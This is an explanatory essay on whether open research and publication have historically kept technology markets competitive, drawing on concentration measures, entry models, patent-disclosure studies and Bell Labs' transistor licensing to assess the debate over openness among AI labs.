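# Did Open Research Keep New Technologies Competitive? The Historical Evidence and What It Implies for AI

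## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Open research norms are the custom of publishing results and methods so that anyone, including rivals, can read them. The custom took shape in academic science in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and companies have followed it to very different degrees. AI companies followed it closely for a while, and as late as 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The frontier labs, which are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now keep much of what they know to themselves. Many people in the field see this change as a threat to competition. Their worry rests on an older and more general idea, that no firm can hold its lead for long when a new technology's research is open.

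In its strongest form, the claim is that when a leader publishes how its technology works, rivals learn with little effort or expense what took the leader years to find out. Some of them use that knowledge to enter the market, and eventually one makes the product better or cheaper and displaces the leader.

The economics of knowledge supports the part of the claim about cheap learning. Paul David's *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (2003) explains that any number of people can use an idea at once without wearing it out, and that once someone has paid for the discovery, each further use costs almost nothing beyond teaching people to understand it. Ideas are also hard to keep secret while in use, because a firm that shows off a new result reveals that the result is possible, which helps others find out how to achieve it. But David was explaining why open science makes knowledge grow faster,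 and his argument doesn't establish who ends up selling the product.

The warning about AI does not follow from the chain alone. Even if publication always led to leaders being overtaken, secrecy might not protect them, because rivals can learn in other ways. They can hire the leader's staff, take its product apart or, in AI, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. So there are two claims to test. The first is that publication is enough to make leadership contestable, meaning that outsiders can realistically take it over. The second is that leadership is not contestable without publication.

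### Advocates and doubters

OpenAI began with a version of this argument. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defense against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could hold the power alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the remark in his 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and described a mechanism. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them should be able to work near the state of the art. Bostrom thought this would make it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI. He also saw a danger, since a developer in a close race cannot pause for safety work without giving up its lead.

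*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of the extreme case of this idea. If each of N labs published every capability finding immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and each would have a 1/N chance of winning. This benchmark assumes complete and immediate publication, and it covers only labs already in the race, not whether others could afford to join.

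Most of today's advocates of open research argue from history. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski wrote that a market isn't truly competitive if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a handful of secretive labs. Konwinski is a computer scientist and entrepreneur whose Laude Institute convened a meeting of open-AI researchers in San Francisco that year. He cites the internet as a precedent: telephone and computing companies had every incentive to make it a closed system, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built it so that nobody needed permission to join. In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), Stanford professors John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning traced AI's progress to algorithms, datasets and code that researchers had shared openly.

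Companies have joined in, but to defend a different kind of openness. In July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter supporting open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) draws on the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed, including Amazon, Nvidia and, later, OpenAI, and that the aim was evidently to head off a US government ban or limit on such models. The commentator Martin Alderson made the economic case in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, arguing that without open weights, a few labs protected by huge barriers to competition could turn customers' current savings into profit. Alderson added that this fear may prove unwarranted if better hardware makes a good-enough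 model easier to train.

Many of the largest technology companies back open AI, even though it is supposed to expose them to more competition. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made this point in *Open (For Business)*, the best-known rebuttal of the claim, observing that the loudest lobbyists for exempting open AI from regulation came from these companies. They concluded that maximal openness is necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient. Even a fully documented model that anyone may reuse does not supply the computing power needed to build the next one from scratch, or to run the current one for millions of users. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they added that people often apply to AI an idea of openness that belongs to software.

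Market behavior gives the doubters some support. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines two strong Chinese open-weight models, R1 and the later Kimi K3, and finds that many users kept paying several times as much for closed models, partly because switching is costly. But some US firms have already moved work to the Chinese models to save money, so closed models are not guaranteed to be protected from open competition.

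The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Konwinski concedes that training a new frontier model costs billions and that even a well-funded research commons would not match the largest private budgets. The camps still disagree about how much openness can help an outsider who lacks that money.

### Four things that "open" can mean

People disagree partly because "openness" can mean different things. Bostrom described it as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree, and judging competition requires considering four of them separately.

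Anyone can read published knowledge, but publication alone doesn't give everyone the right to use it. An inventor who patents an invention must describe it publicly, but nobody else may use it without a license, meaning legal permission, until the patent expires. A license may be free or expensive, and the owner may grant it voluntarily or under a court order.

A third form of openness is training people in know-how that is hard to write down, which economists call tacit knowledge. It spreads mainly through practice, teaching or hiring, so a firm can have the papers and the license and still fail to make the product work. The last form is releasing the product itself, which means the source code in software and the model's weights in AI. A lab can release weights without disclosing the data and methods behind them, or publish a method without releasing the model it trained with it.

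Most discussions of AI cover only some of this. Widder and colleagues sort open systems by transparency, reusability and extensibility, which correspond roughly to publication, permission and release. *Unbundling AI Openness* separates weights, training data, architecture and operating information. Neither list includes teaching people to use what they receive.

Open publication has seldom occurred without other factors that affect competition. Companies that adopted the transistor in the 1950s received licenses and training along with the physics. The internet's protocols came with free permission to use them, and often with working code. In drugs, the underlying biology is usually public, but the molecule is patented. Crediting the transistor industry to open research therefore overlooks the role of licenses and training. The useful cases are those in which some of these factors were present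 and others were missing.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is how much of a market's sales a few firms hold. The simplest measure is the combined share of the four largest firms. If five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of sales, the four-firm share is 95 percent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) includes every firm's market share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For the five firms, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with twenty equal firms scores 20 × 25 = 500.

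Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. If one firm held 80 percent and four others held 5 percent each, the four-firm share would still be 95 percent, but the HHI would rise to 6,500. With n equally sized firms the index is 10,000/n, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce it.

| Shares (percent) | Four-firm share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
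| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 95% | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 95% | 6,500 | 1.5 |
| Twenty firms at 5 each | 20% | 500 | 20 |

US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. This threshold comes from *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, which they confirmed in February 2025. Five equal firms score 2,000, and unequal shares score higher, so a market with five or fewer sellers is always highly concentrated.

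These figures all depend on how the analyst defines the market. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, recalls Jeff Bezos telling Congress in 2020 that Amazon had less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion market. That was true of all retail worldwide, but Amazon's share of online shopping in the United States was far higher. The figures also depend on whether the analyst measures usage or revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed AI models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, leaving open models with about 20 percent and 4 percent. When shares are hard to measure, the agencies sometimes just count the significant competitors, which may be a more honest approach for AI.

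The HHI also doesn't show whether a market's leader can be displaced, because it doesn't depend on which firm holds which share. If the five firms in the example traded places every two years, with a different one holding the 40 percent each time, the index would stay at 2,850. A market with one firm at 20 percent and eighty at 1 percent scores only 480, yet it could have had the same leader for fifty years. *AI and the Economy* (2026) takes the optimistic view that dominance has rarely been permanent and that the job of policy is to keep markets open to entry. Entry and changes of leader are the direct evidence on the claim about open research, while the HHI mostly helps to show how much market share newcomers won.

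### Why the inventor may lose and the newcomer still not win

The economist David Teece's 1986 framework, revised in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, explains who profits from an invention largely in terms of appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability is how far an innovator can keep others from copying and profiting from its innovation, through patents, secrecy or the difficulty of copying it. Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution or regulatory approval.

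The CT scanner is Teece's leading example. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to see their importance. Appropriability was weak because a competent rival could take apart a scanner once it was on the market and copy its essential features. General Electric and a company called Technicare could do that, and they already had experienced sales forces and a reputation for service. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI in market share, and General Electric soon passed Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and that year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to turn to a rescuer.

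The knowledge spread, and the leader lost its position to one of the largest companies in America. In Teece's terms, publication weakens appropriability, so it should make it harder for the innovator to profit. Who gains depends on the complementary assets. If they are generic, like a factory that can make any kind of running shoe, a newcomer can buy or rent them. If they are specialized and a few firms own them, those firms have the advantage, and Teece thought that in the extreme case they could conceivably take all of the profit.

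Early on, while rival designs are still competing, volumes are small and specialized assets matter little. Once one design has won, price, scale and distribution determine which firms succeed. If Teece is right, open research should help newcomers most in a technology's first years and progressively less after that.

### The test

A comparison of industries should therefore record what was open in each of the four senses, what stayed scarce, who entered, and whether the leaders fell. A technology whose leader published its research, granted nothing else, and lost its place to a newcomer would strongly support the claim. Publication was not enough if research was open and the same firms stayed on top, and it was not necessary if a leader kept its secrets and fell anyway, as EMI more or less did. Formal models of entry can predict which outcome is likely under which costs.

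Cause and effect are hard to separate because firms choose how open to be. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that can profit even if it shares a new technique, because it owns ore deposits that the technique makes more valuable. If leading firms publish when their other assets protect them, openness and lasting dominance will appear together even though neither caused the other. It is just as likely that competition makes firms more secretive. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that corporate AI publishing has fallen since competition intensified, so rivalry may be part of the reason. The best evidence comes from cases in which an outside body, such as a court or legislature, forced a firm to be more open.

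Much of the careful statistical work measures follow-on innovation, the later inventions that build on an earlier one, often by counting the patents that cite the original. That is a good measure for David's question about the growth of knowledge, but a poor one for market share. Citations can double while the leader's share stays the same, and the citing firms may be other incumbents, or small companies that end up selling their inventions to the leader.

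The famous cases are also a selected sample. People remember the transistor and the internet because they spread, while historians rarely write about well-published technologies that attracted no entrants. Teece's cases have a similar problem, since he wanted to explain why innovators lose and was likely to choose innovators who lost. The conclusion can depend on the end date too. Teece judged that by the end of 1984 IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple in personal computers. Two decades later IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo, and Apple was still making computers.

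## How publication lowers the cost of entry, and when it does not

Ideas are easy to share, which creates a problem for markets. Richard Nelson described it in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, and David builds on their work. A discovery is worth the sum of its value to everyone who uses it, and no single buyer will pay that much. Buyers also want to know what they are getting, but explaining an idea gives part of it away. Companies therefore do too little research unless patents or secrecy let them stop others from using their discoveries, and then fewer people benefit from the results.

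Academic science pays for discovery in another way. Universities pay a salary that doesn't depend on results and add rewards, such as promotions and prizes, for new findings. A second paper announcing the same finding is worth little, so the rewards go to whoever got there first. Partha Dasgupta and David showed in 1994 that this gives scientists a selfish reason to disclose quickly, since they can hardly claim priority for a result that nobody has seen. Because other scientists judge the work, researchers tend to favor results that help other researchers over the product designs that a would-be competitor may need more.

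Readers must first learn enough to understand a paper. This one-time expense hardly affects the growth of knowledge, but for a company deciding whether to enter a market, it is part of the cost of entry.

### Entry at a fixed cost

The room publication makes for new firms depends on what share of the entry cost it removes. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives a way to calculate this, and Duvall and Ford's *Changing Industry Structure* (2001) sets out the steps. Each firm that enters pays a sunk cost F, which it cannot recover if it leaves. The entrants then make the same product at the same cost per unit and sell it to customers who spend a total of S whatever the price. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given.

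With N firms in the market, the price settles at N/(N − 1) times the production cost, which makes the profit margin 1/N of the price. Each firm has sales of S/N, so before paying for entry it earns

S/N × 1/N = S/N².

Firms keep entering until S/N² has fallen to F, so N = √(S/F).

Let S be 100 and the entry cost F be 4. The market supports five firms, each earning 100/25 = 4, just enough to cover the cost of entry. A sixth firm stays out because each firm would then earn only 2.8. Now suppose that 3 of the 4 units are the cost of rediscovering what the leader already knows. Publication removes that cost, so F falls to 1 and the market can support ten firms. The HHI falls from 2,000 to 1,000, and the price falls from 25 percent to 11 percent above production cost.

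If rediscovery accounts for only 0.5 of the 4 units, though, F falls to 3.5. The formula then gives 5.3, so the market still has room for only five firms. Publication has to remove about 30 percent of the entry cost to make room for a sixth firm, and three-quarters of it to make room for ten.

Intense price competition can also keep entrants out. Duvall and Ford consider firms that undercut each other until the price equals production cost. If two or more firms entered, none could recover even a small entry cost, so only one enters, and it charges a monopoly price. If publication would leave every firm selling an identical product at cost, potential entrants who foresee this may stay out.

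### Entry when rivals compete on quality

In many technologies, the cost of entry is not fixed. Firms choose how much to spend on research, and how much is enough depends on what their rivals spend. Sutton's other model covers this case. In it, a firm spends a·u^γ to make a product of quality u, where the minimum quality is 1. The number a sets the overall cost of research, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how steeply that cost rises, so 1 percent more quality costs about γ percent more. Customers buy the product with the most quality for its price.

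Suppose again that five firms sell at minimum quality, with S = 100, a = 4 and γ = 4, so each has spent 4 and earns 4. A firm's earnings equal S times the square of its market share. With N equal firms, a firm that alone raises its quality by 1 percent gains about ((N − 1)/N)² percentage points of share. For one of the five, share rises from 20 to about 20.64 percent and earnings rise from 4 to about 4.26. The improvement costs only 0.16, so it is profitable for any of the five. If they all make it, each share returns to 20 percent and each firm has spent 4.16 to earn 4, so at least one must leave.

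Two conditions describe where this process ends. Firms stop raising quality when the next 1 percent costs as much as it brings in:

γ·a·u^γ = 2S(N − 1)²/N³.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, use Sutton's version of this condition. Entry stops when earnings only just cover spending:

S/N² = a·u^γ.

Replacing a·u^γ in the upper equation with S/N² gives γS/N² = 2S(N − 1)²/N³. Multiplying both sides by N²/S leaves γ = 2(N − 1)²/N, which rearranges to

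N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2.

S and a no longer appear in the equation. With γ = 4, the solution is about 3.7, so the market can support three firms, and a fourth would lose money. The table compares this market with one in which F is fixed, without rounding the number of firms.

| Market size S | Research cost (F or a) | Firms, fixed entry cost | Firms, quality race (γ = 4) | Quality in the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
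| 100 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 | 3.7 | 3.66 |

When research becomes four times cheaper for everybody, each firm in the quality race spends the same amount as before and gets 41 percent more quality, so no room opens for a newcomer. A larger market doesn't make room either, because the existing firms spend the extra revenue on improvement. Publication could add firms by raising γ, but that would mean making further quality improvements more expensive. The market holds 2.6 firms at γ = 2 and 5.8 at γ = 8.

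The cancellation is exact only when firms are identical, can't recover what they spend, and face a single formula for the costs of entry and improvement. Duvall and Ford also treat the case in which firms pay a separate set-up fee. Cutting that fee lowers concentration at any given market size, but the effect shrinks as the market grows, because quality spending grows with the market and the fee does not. So publication that lowers only the set-up fee can still add firms in a small, young market.

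Buyers can still do well in a market with few firms. In Ford and Stern's numerical example of the model, the number of firms the market can support peaks at about 3.2 and then falls toward 2.6 as the market grows, yet quality per dollar keeps rising. Easy access to rivals' results may also increase research spending. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* (1998) analyzes firms that hold back on research because each expects the others to escalate if it doesn't. That restraint breaks down when knowledge spills over easily and patents are weak, so weaker protection can lead to more investment.

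### When followers gain more than leaders

Publication usually lowers research costs more for followers than for the leader, because the leader has already paid for what it publishes. With two firms in Sutton's model, each firm's market share is its quality divided by the sum of the two qualities. If the leader's quality is 3 and the follower's is 1, the follower gets 25 percent of a market of 100 and earns 6.25 before the cost of entry. Doubling both qualities would leave the follower's share and earnings the same. But if the leader's paper raises only the follower's quality, from 1 to 2, the follower gets 40 percent and earns 16. If entry costs 10, the follower can enter profitably only with the paper.

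The leader gains more than the follower from a published idea that is new to both firms and takes money to apply. When the leader has 75 percent of the market, a 1 percent improvement in its quality brings it about 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the same improvement by the follower, so the leader can afford to spend three times as much on turning a new idea into a better product. Followers gain most when a paper reveals an idea that the leader already uses and has not yet moved on from, and that costs little to apply.

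The last of these conditions is often the hardest to meet. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, and that firms acquire it largely by doing research themselves. Free knowledge can therefore lead a firm to spend more on its own research, because that research helps it use what others give away.

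An entrant therefore saves less from publication than it might appear. In the earlier example, the fixed entry cost was 4, of which 3 was rediscovery. If a newcomer needs a laboratory costing 2.5 to understand the leader's papers, publication saves it only 0.5, and the number of firms stays at five. Established rivals that already have laboratories can use the papers as soon as they appear.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

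A company that publishes its research pays for knowledge that its competitors can use, so it needs a reason to publish. One reason is hiring. Scientists build their reputations on published work, so an employer that forbids publishing must choose from fewer candidates or pay them more. Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, list other reasons that economists have found, including a better reputation, common standards that let products work together, and the expectation that rivals will share in return. Some reasons are specific to one company. Bell, for example, had an antitrust case to consider when it shared the transistor.

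Companies also give away one thing to make money on another. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* describes how IBM supported the free operating system Linux, which weakened Microsoft's Windows and helped IBM sell hardware. Facebook did something similar with its suppliers in 2011, when it launched the Open Compute Project to publish designs for data-center hardware that it had previously bought as proprietary products. When other companies use the free designs, production volumes rise, which lowers the price Facebook pays, and makers of closed equipment lose business. According to the project, its designs were 24 percent cheaper to run. This kind of openness can disrupt the server market without making it easier to start a rival to Facebook, since a company has good reason to publish designs for what it buys but not for what it sells.

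Firms have less reason to publish when competitors make good use of what they read. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer tested this in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), using about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. This is a problem for the claim that publication helps rivals challenge a leader, because the leader has the strongest reason to withhold research when rivals can use it to catch up. It may stop publishing altogether, or publish some results and hold back others, as early chip makers did.

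Yet competitors have sometimes shared technical knowledge for decades. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen identified the best-known case, which he called collective invention. In the Cleveland district of northeast England, nineteenth-century ironmakers told each other and the engineering press how they built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces performed. Each firm used the others' results when it built its next furnace. The furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80, used hotter blasts, and burned less fuel.

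Bessen and Nuvolari explain why this did not destroy the ironmakers' profits, and their explanation applies to other episodes in textiles and steel. A new technology usually coexists with the old one for years. Suppose old plants make a ton for 10 and new plants make it for 7, but there are too few new plants to supply the whole market. The price stays near 10 because buyers still need the old plants. If one new-plant owner finds a way to produce for 6, it earns about 4 a ton whether or not it tells the other new-plant owners, and if it does, they may share their own improvements in return. When the new plants can supply everyone, the old ones close and the price drops toward the new cost. From then on, sharing an improvement reduces the sharer's profit, which fits the fact that many of these episodes were temporary.

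The number of new plants stayed small largely because few people could build and run them. In the cases Bessen and Nuvolari studied, firms using the new technology earned high profits for a decade or more while sharing it. The sharing sped up progress a great deal, but firms kept sharing because entry was hard.

### Tests of disclosure by itself

Patents are convenient for studying the effect of publication alone. When a change affects only when or where people can read them, and not the legal rights, its effects come close to isolating the value of reading them.

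The United States made such a change in 1999. It had kept patent applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The new law required applications filed on or after November 29, 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the plan, arguing that it would harm inventors. Congress let applicants opt out of publication if they gave up foreign protection.

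Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, measured the effect of the American law that introduced publication at 18 months, using 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003. To estimate what would have happened without the law, they compared these with European patents on the same inventions, which had always been published at 18 months. Later patents cited the American ones 14.7 percent more often over ten years, and the first citations arrived 25 to 29 percent sooner. Citations by the patents' own owners did not rise significantly, so the increase came mostly from outsiders. Very similar inventions became less common, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly working on the same thing.

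The gain went to firms in fields where the patent office had been slow. Firms whose applications were published an extra 16 months earlier increased their research spending by about 4 percent. In the version published in 2023, Hegde and colleagues estimated that publication came about a year and a half sooner on average. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, a related study of biomedical inventions, found that owners licensed them about 10 months sooner after the law. Publication evidently helped sellers of ideas find buyers, but a license can just as easily strengthen an established company as help a new one enter the market.

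Patent libraries show more clearly who benefits. Before the internet, people could search the full text of American patents only at the patent office near Washington or at a few designated libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the government then set out to have one in every state, which it achieved in 1997. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, studied 45 openings. They counted patents by inventors within 15 miles of each library in the five years before and after it opened, and compared them with patents around similar libraries that held other government documents.

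Local patenting rose by 18 percent in the preferred estimate, or 3.2 patents a year for every 100,000 residents. Alternative estimates ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents describe inventions most precisely. The increase came mainly from patents containing technical words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere, as one would expect if inventors were learning from what they read.

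Libraries applied to join the program, so they may have joined just as local invention was about to take off. As a stricter test, Furman and colleagues compared places that had a patent library with places that would get one later. Patenting still rose by about 13 percent, but only young and small firms gained significantly in this comparison. Young firms, those that had first patented no more than three years before the library opened, gained 1.6 patents per 100,000 residents, about as many as they averaged in that sample. Large firms presumably had patent attorneys and could already get the documents. The access was also cheap. In a 1991 survey, the average library spent about $14,000 a year on its patent collection and $43,000 on the staff.

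This is the best evidence that reading alone helps outsiders, though it counts patents, and a young firm with a patent may never sell a product. Two other results concern products and businesses. Furman and colleagues cite work by Daniel Gross on inventions that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. He found that technical terms from secret chemical patents were less likely to appear later in product catalogs. In an earlier version of the library study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) found more new businesses and jobs near the libraries that opened. They also found that the boost to patenting ended when the internet arrived, because people no longer had to live near a library to read patents easily.

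## The transistor: publication with licenses and training

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, gave other companies much more help with the transistor than a patent library provides. It published the science, sold licenses on standard terms, taught buyers how to make the device and printed the lessons. By 1959 newcomers had most of the market. This is probably the best historical case for open research, but it is hard to interpret, because Bell offered several kinds of openness at nearly the same time, mostly to companies that did not compete with it.

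### What Bell offered

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, as vacuum tubes did before it, but the tubes were bulky and often burned out. On December 23, 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs demonstrated a crude amplifier made from germanium and wires, and over the next five weeks their colleague William Shockley worked out the principle behind a better design. Bell applied for patents in June 1948 and announced the invention on July 1. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, Bell told the military only a week before the announcement so that officials could not keep the device secret on national security grounds.

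The main patents came out in 1950 and 1951, and from then on anyone could read them. They gave readers no right to make a transistor, and they left out much of the practical knowledge that a manufacturer needed. Bell supplied both. In September 1951 it held a symposium for engineers working on military applications. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for companies, where more than 100 people from about 40 firms studied manufacturing techniques. They also toured the transistor factory of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Engineers nicknamed the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook", and the Computer History Museum's *1952* describes them as the bible of the 1950s semiconductor industry. (Semiconductors are the materials, such as germanium and silicon, that transistors are made of, and the word also covers the devices themselves.)

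A license cost $25,000 in advance, about $245,000 in 2021 dollars. Bell counted this sum toward later royalties but never refunded it, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). The royalty was 5 percent of a transistor's selling price until Bell cut it to 2 percent in 1953. Hearing-aid makers paid nothing, in honor of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

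EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* reproduces AT&T's list of the 35 original licensees. Nineteen had apparently signed by the end of March 1952, before the course began, and 14 more signed in April. The licensees included IBM, Raytheon, Philips and Siemens, but also the Bulova Watch Company and National Cash Register. Burgess (2011) recounts that Texas Instruments, which had grown out of an oil-exploration business, announced its license to employees in March. Buying a license didn't guarantee that a company would produce transistors, and Arnold Engineering, the first name on the list, seems never to have made any.

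Sony, the best-known beneficiary, was not an original licensee but applied for a license in 1953. By 1957 it had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. The Computer History Museum names Sony as a participant in the April course, but Sony is not on AT&T's list of the 37 companies that attended.

### Why a telephone monopoly shared its invention

In January 1949, six months after Bell announced the transistor, the US government sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment and asked the court to break up the company. Many historians regard the generous licenses as an attempt to appease the government. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for the transistor.

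Bell's engineers also said they shared the transistor because they expected other companies to improve it, which would give AT&T the better components it needed for its telephone network. Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, quote an AT&T vice president who compared sharing the invention to casting bread on the water, adding that "sometimes it comes back angel food cake." The remark appeared in a magazine in 1968, and the internal memos that make the same argument date from about a decade after the licenses. By then sharing had turned out well, so the engineers may have remembered more foresight than they had. But AT&T had exchanged patent licenses with other companies long before the lawsuit, which suggests that legal pressure was not the only reason for sharing.

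Either way, AT&T had little to lose by sharing the transistor. It owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. Regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, so telephone customers in effect paid for Bell Labs. A company that used Bell's patents to make radios or hearing aids took no sales from AT&T. Like the mining company in Bostrom's example, AT&T owned an asset, its telephone network, that became more valuable as the shared technique improved.

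Sharing did not lead AT&T to cut its research either. The company spent a steady 0.5 percent of operating revenue on research from 1949 to 1960, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Because revenue more than doubled, the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. A company whose main business was selling transistors would have had much more to lose from sharing them.

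### What licenses and training added to the patents

Nagler and colleagues measured what happened after the 1952 course. They collected the patents of Bell researchers who had worked on the transistor and matched 72 of these patents with patents from other companies that had the same year, technical field, and number of citations before 1952. They then counted how often other companies cited each group from 1953 until the patents expired.

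Citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. Anyone could read the patents in both groups, so publishing the patents cannot explain the difference. The estimate mainly captures the effect of the licenses, training and manuals that Bell added.

Nagler and colleagues used AT&T's attendance lists and its list of original licensees to separate the effect of training from the effect of holding a license. The table gives their estimates on a scale where the comparison patents as a whole score 1.48.

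| Companies citing the patents | Comparison level | Increase after 1952 | Percent increase | Share of total increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended a symposium | 0.11 | 0.66 | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 1.37 | 1.36 | 99% | 67% |
| Original licensee | 0.04 | 0.40 | 925% | 20% |
| Not an original licensee | 1.44 | 1.62 | 113% | 80% |

Companies that sent people to Bell increased their citations of the patents far more, in relative terms, than other companies did. Training probably explains part of this, but these companies were also the ones most interested in transistors, and Bell chose some of them, so they would have cited the patents more often even if the training had been useless.

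Two-thirds of the increase came from companies that did not attend. Citations also more than doubled among companies that neither attended nor held an original license. Nagler and colleagues conclude that many inventors could manage with the patents, Bell's books and a license. This result gives the most support to the view that written knowledge is enough, but it has two weaknesses. Nagler and colleagues don't know who bought licenses after the original group, so the non-attendees include later licensees such as Sony. It is also unclear how early outsiders could buy the books. Nagler and colleagues date the commercial edition to 1952, but the Computer History Museum lists it under 1958, several years after the surge in citations began.

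The price of the license seems to have mattered less than its availability. Citations did not rise further after 1956, when the royalty on these patents fell to zero. The earlier cut, from 5 to 2 percent, came too soon after the course to separate their effects.

The gains did not reach every market. Nagler and colleagues called an industry highly concentrated if its eight largest firms had more than 60 percent of sales. Patents used in such industries did not cite the transistor patents more often after 1952, and the whole increase came from less concentrated industries. Patents related to telecommunications showed no increase either. Young and small firms accounted for about 30 percent of the total, and their citations grew only slightly faster than those of other firms.

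Nagler and colleagues name three limitations. An invention as important as the transistor has no good match, and even the most-cited comparison patent, for a television apparatus, had a much narrower range of uses. They therefore also compared different groups of companies citing the same Bell patents, and got similar results. They cannot tell whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. Because training came with the license, they cannot fully separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

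### Free patents, but no customers

The antitrust suit ended in January 1956 with a settlement known as a consent decree. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup because it relied on Bell Labs for military research, and the government gave up all three demands. Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free licenses did not extend to General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell.

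The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. It was almost the reverse of the 1999 law on publishing patent applications, because it gave people the right to use inventions they could already read about. It does not perfectly isolate the effect of that right, because Bell also had to give American licensees technical information.

Watzinger and colleagues studied 4,533 of these patents, all older than the lawsuit, and compared them with 70,180 similar patents owned by others. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than they otherwise would have. The increase began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had proposed free or cheap licensing in 1954 and word had spread. The three excluded companies, and a fourth that already shared patents with Bell, did not cite Bell's patents more often. If Bell's fields had just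 become more popular, those companies should have increased their citations too.

After the decree, young and small firms and individual inventors increased their citations to Bell patents by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. They supplied about 70 percent of the increase, although they made only a third of all citations to Bell patents. Before the decree, Bell preferred to trade licenses for licenses, which put firms with few patents at a disadvantage. Free licenses removed the need to negotiate. That may be why small firms gained more from the decree than from the $25,000 transistor licenses, though the two groups of patents were also very different.

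The 17 percent figure is much lower than the 135 percent for the transistor, but the gap does not measure the value of training. The 1956 patents covered all of Bell's inventions, including many minor ones, and the patents in the study had only about four years left before expiring.

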